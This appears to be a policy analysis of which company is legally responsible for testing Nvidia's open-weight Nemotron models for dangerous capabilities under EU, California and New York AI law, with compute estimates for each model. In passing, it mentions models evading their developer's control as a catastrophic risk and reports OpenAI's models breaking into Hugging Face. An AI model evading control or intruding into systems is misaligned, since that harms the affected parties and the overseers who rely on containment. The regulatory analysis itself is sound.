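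The law makes someone responsible for testing in some cases, depending mainly on how much compute was used to train the model. By rough estimates, the EU's rules presume that Nemotron-4 340B poses a systemic risk, but don't presume this of the far more capable Nemotron 3 Ultra. They probably don't make Nvidia responsible for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. California's law covers none of the three models, and New York's probably won't either.

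### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on a model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model as a free download counts as placing it on the market, and the provider can be based anywhere. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the interpretation of these rules on which the Commission bases its enforcement, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider, so the duties for Nemotron 3 Ultra fall on Nvidia, not Hugging Face.

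EU law comes closest to requiring dangerous-capability tests in its rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which carry the heaviest duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

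A model belongs to this class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". That is broader than Nvidia's definition of a frontier model, which requires a model to exceed them. The Act presumes that a model is this capable once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. It can't contest it by arguing that safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

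A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties for its own version.

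The Commission argues that this much extra training would change the risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present, and presents this as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without much paperwork. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the document itself is dated 18 July 2025, so the later date is probably a mistake and not a sign of a revised rule.

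Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Optional paid support doesn't disqualify them. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a systemic risk.

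Without the exemption, the technical documentation would include the testing process and the evaluation results. A company can therefore release an open model in the EU without showing the authorities any safety tests, provided the model is not classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by arguing that open models are already transparent. That is true of Nemotron 3 Ultra's architecture and much of its training data, but published weights don't reveal whether the developer tested for weapons uplift.

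| Date | What changes under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed some of the Act, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains, but the delay applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those inside regulated products, and does not change the dates in the table.

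Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security for systemic-risk models. In September 2026, the Commission's list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Nvidia or Meta. The Commission notes that new signatures can take time to appear. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but it has to explain how it meets them and may receive more requests for information.

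### How much compute the Nemotron models used

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. All the figures in the table are estimates and cover pretraining only.

| Model | Calculation | Estimated operations | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 times |
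| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.66 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 times |

Nemotron-4 340B is clearly above the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in such estimates, and 70% of 1.8 × 10²⁵ is still about 1.3 × 10²⁵. But EU law did not require Nvidia to test the model for severe risks when it released the weights in June 2024, because the duties did not yet apply. Nvidia has until August 2027 to comply. It could then argue that the model is far from the most advanced, and it would very likely succeed, since Llama-3-70B was already better at short programming tasks when Nemotron-4 came out.

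**Nemotron 3 Ultra** is harder to classify, because the Commission's compute total covers more than pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data that the provider keeps private. It excludes the generation of public synthetic data and the training of teacher and reward models. These exclusions lower Ultra's total, because Nvidia trained more than ten specialised teachers for it and has published much of its data. Using a less demanding 4-bit number format for most of the pretraining doesn't lower the total, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

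Ultra would reach the threshold with another 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Reinforcement learning takes roughly eight operations per active parameter for each token, two to write the token and six to learn from it. Nvidia would therefore have needed about 7.7 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning to close the gap:

3.4 × 10²⁴ / (8 × 55 billion) ≈ 7.7 trillion

That is well over a third as much text as pretraining used, which seems too much for this stage. Ultra is probably below the threshold, although nobody outside Nvidia can be sure from this calculation.

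The duties already applied when Nvidia released Ultra in June 2026. If Ultra is below the threshold and Nvidia's open licence qualifies for the exemption, EU law mainly requires Nvidia to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. If Ultra is above the threshold, Nvidia had to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and assess its risks, unless it showed that Ultra was not among the most advanced models.

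Training compute is a poor guide to which of these two models needs testing. Nemotron-4 340B could handle only short texts, while Nvidia sells Ultra for running agents on long tasks. Ultra activates only a tenth of its parameters for each token and was built after two more years of progress in data and training methods, so it is far more capable despite taking fewer operations to train.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 threshold because dozens of models would soon exceed it. As of April, the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would exempt Nemotron-4 340B from the presumption but would not extend it to Ultra. An update would also need some measure of what models can do.

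### Llama-Nemotron Ultra and the one-third rule

Meta trained the base model for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, so whether Nvidia counts as a provider depends on how much compute it added. The threshold is one third of Llama 3.1 405B's estimated compute, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows an estimate of what Nvidia used, based on figures in *Llama-Nemotron* and two assumptions.

| Stage | Calculation | Estimated operations |
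|---|---|---|
| Repair after shrinking the model | 6 × 253 billion × 153 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 253 billion × 33 million examples × 10,000 tokens each (assumed) | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Reinforcement learning | 140,000 H100-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (assumed) | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| **Total** | | **9.3 × 10²³** |

The reinforcement learning comes to less than 2% of the limit, and the three stages together to about 8%. The total leaves out the search for a smaller design and the computation DeepSeek-R1 used to generate the training examples. The Commission would not count the computation for the examples, because Nvidia published that dataset. Even if the true total were ten times higher, Nvidia would still be under the limit.

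By this indicator, Nvidia is not the provider of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Meta remains the provider of Llama 3.1 405B and has until August 2027 to comply. Meta's duties concern the model it released, and the guidelines don't specify how far it must anticipate what others will do with the weights. It is therefore possible that nobody has a duty to test Nvidia's version, which has stronger reasoning.

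Nvidia's modification significantly changed the model, which is the Commission's underlying criterion. Nvidia achieved the large gain on GPQA-Diamond with less than 3% of the compute Meta used. The one-third rule suits modifications that train a model on much more text, because compute grows with the amount of text. Training a model to reason can change it with much less compute.

The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still decide that Nvidia is the provider. Ultra would then be a systemic-risk model, because a provider that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to produce them. Nvidia would have until August 2027 to comply, since it released Ultra in April 2025.

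The rule can also miss a large increase in compute when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each added 30% to the compute of the model they started from, the last version would have used about 2.2 times as much compute as the first (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), but none of the companies would have crossed the threshold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 is more relevant to dangerous-capability testing than the EU's rules are. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it concerns catastrophic risk, the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

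Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing these risks. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card or model card. Publishing weights counts as a release. If SB 53 covered Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia would have been legally required to include such results in its published documents.

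SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Nvidia easily meets the other condition for a large frontier developer, annual revenue above $500 million, but it pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra with about one-fifteenth of the law's compute threshold. The other two releases are also below the threshold, and both came out before the law took effect in January 2026.

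California's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". This clearly stops a developer from splitting up its own training to stay under the threshold, but the rule is less clear when the earlier model belongs to another company. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, which suggests that it does not cover a company making small changes to another company's frontier model. Under that reading, a company could make a very capable model more dangerous without having to report anything.

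SB 53 also addresses marginal risk by letting developers disregard information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could defend a release by pointing to a textbook, but not by pointing out that Kimi K2.6 gives the same answers. This rules out the best defence of releasing Nemotron 3 Ultra without published tests, but only for models above the threshold.

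California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that left it close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It now has the same $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The details could change because the state's financial regulator can write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*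 (2026) explains. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), covers models that someone else has modified. Under the memo, a frontier developer that reports an incident involving such a model may explain the limits of what it knows about the incident. The original developer may therefore have to report harm from a version it did not make, but the memo doesn't require the modifier to test that version first.

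### Whether a teacher model's outputs create a duty

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra partly on the outputs of other companies' models. Under the EU's rules, the only effect this can have is to add to Ultra's compute total. It doesn't oblige Nvidia to check which hazardous skills Ultra may have learned from those outputs.

Generating training data with a teacher model usually adds little to the compute total. If a teacher with 50 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of private training data, at about two operations per parameter for each token, the total rises by 10²³ operations, or 1% of the threshold. The developer must count discarded answers as well as those it kept. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, which could easily be a hundred times greater and is where the knowledge came from. If the developer had started from the teacher's weights,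 all of that compute would count.

Public synthetic data can be impossible to tell apart from other text online, so the Commission has a practical reason for leaving it out. Nvidia would also have trouble counting a teacher model's training compute when the company that built the teacher keeps the figure secret. But a developer usually knows which models it used on purpose, as Nvidia's card for Ultra shows, and a rule could require it to test its own model for the skills those models are known to have.

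New York came closest to such a rule. As first signed, the RAISE Act covered models made from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the term meant using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. It is unclear whether the March 2026 amendments kept the provision.

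Even the original wording might not have covered Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia's specialised teachers were versions of Ultra, so they were not larger than Ultra. Some of the outside models may have passed 10²⁶ operations, but Nvidia could have argued credibly that Ultra was not similar in capability to the strongest of them, such as GPT-5.5. The definition fits a company that copies one large model into a small one much better than a company that takes mathematics from one model and web searches from another.

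The developer of a teacher model isn't responsible for testing the models trained on its outputs. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025 and had no say in how Nvidia used it. Nvidia is in the same position with Nemotron-4 340B, since it can't know who has trained on the model's outputs.

### Who should do the testing

OpenAI treated testing as the base developer's duty when it retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might before publishing it. The Commission also tends to place the duty there, since the original provider keeps its duties and most modifiers acquire none. One thorough test can inform everyone who later builds on the model, and the base developer makes modifications possible by publishing the weights. But the base developer can't test a version that doesn't exist yet. Nvidia taught Ultra to reason with examples from DeepSeek-R1, which came out about six months after Llama 3.1, so Meta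 could not have tried that method before releasing Llama 3.1.

Meta's model card advises developers to do their own safety tests before they deploy anything built on Llama, which leaves much of the work to the modifier. A modifier has the finished model before anyone else does, knows what it changed and can still decide not to release it. The strongest objection to making modifiers responsible is the burden on the thousands of small teams that fine-tune open models, mostly for harmless purposes. The Commission set its limit high for a similar reason.

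This is a good objection to a duty on everyone who modifies a model, but not to a duty on Nvidia. A rule could require a modifier to repeat the base developer's automated tests whenever its version does much better than the original on science, programming or agent benchmarks. Developers generally run those benchmarks anyway to advertise their models. The rule would clearly apply to Llama-Nemotron Ultra, but not to a model that a firm had taught to sort invoices. It would miss a model that improved only in a narrow field like virology, so it would also need to require testing after training on sensitive subjects.

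Nvidia's cards assign the most specific tasks to the **deployer**, the organisation that puts the model to use. A deployer knows its own users and data, and it decides which tools an agent can reach. No base developer could test all of that in advance. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum said in an interview reported by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the organisation offering the final application, the company behind the underlying technology and the government should share responsibility. The deployer is the weakest choice for testing against severe misuse, because an attacker who runs a private copy of the model is also its deployer.

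Others want a **public body** to do more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from the AI policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding EU duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including compute use and evaluation results. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a good example, because an outsider estimates that it is at two-thirds of the threshold and only Nvidia has the records needed to check.

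The EU has limited capacity to verify tests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents. Like other government testers, a unit of that size will probably give low priority to models such as Ultra. Verification also requires somebody to have already run a test and reported it.

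A public body can therefore check a developer's tests but can't replace them, and most of the remaining ways to assign the duty to test the Nemotron models would give it to Nvidia. If the duty belongs to base developers, Nvidia has it for Nemotron-4 340B and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it pretrained, and Meta has it for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which is built on Meta's Llama. If the duty also belongs to modifiers who greatly improve a model, Nvidia also has it for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Nvidia could avoid the duty for all three models only if testing were mainly the job of the people who download the weights, and they can't start until after release.
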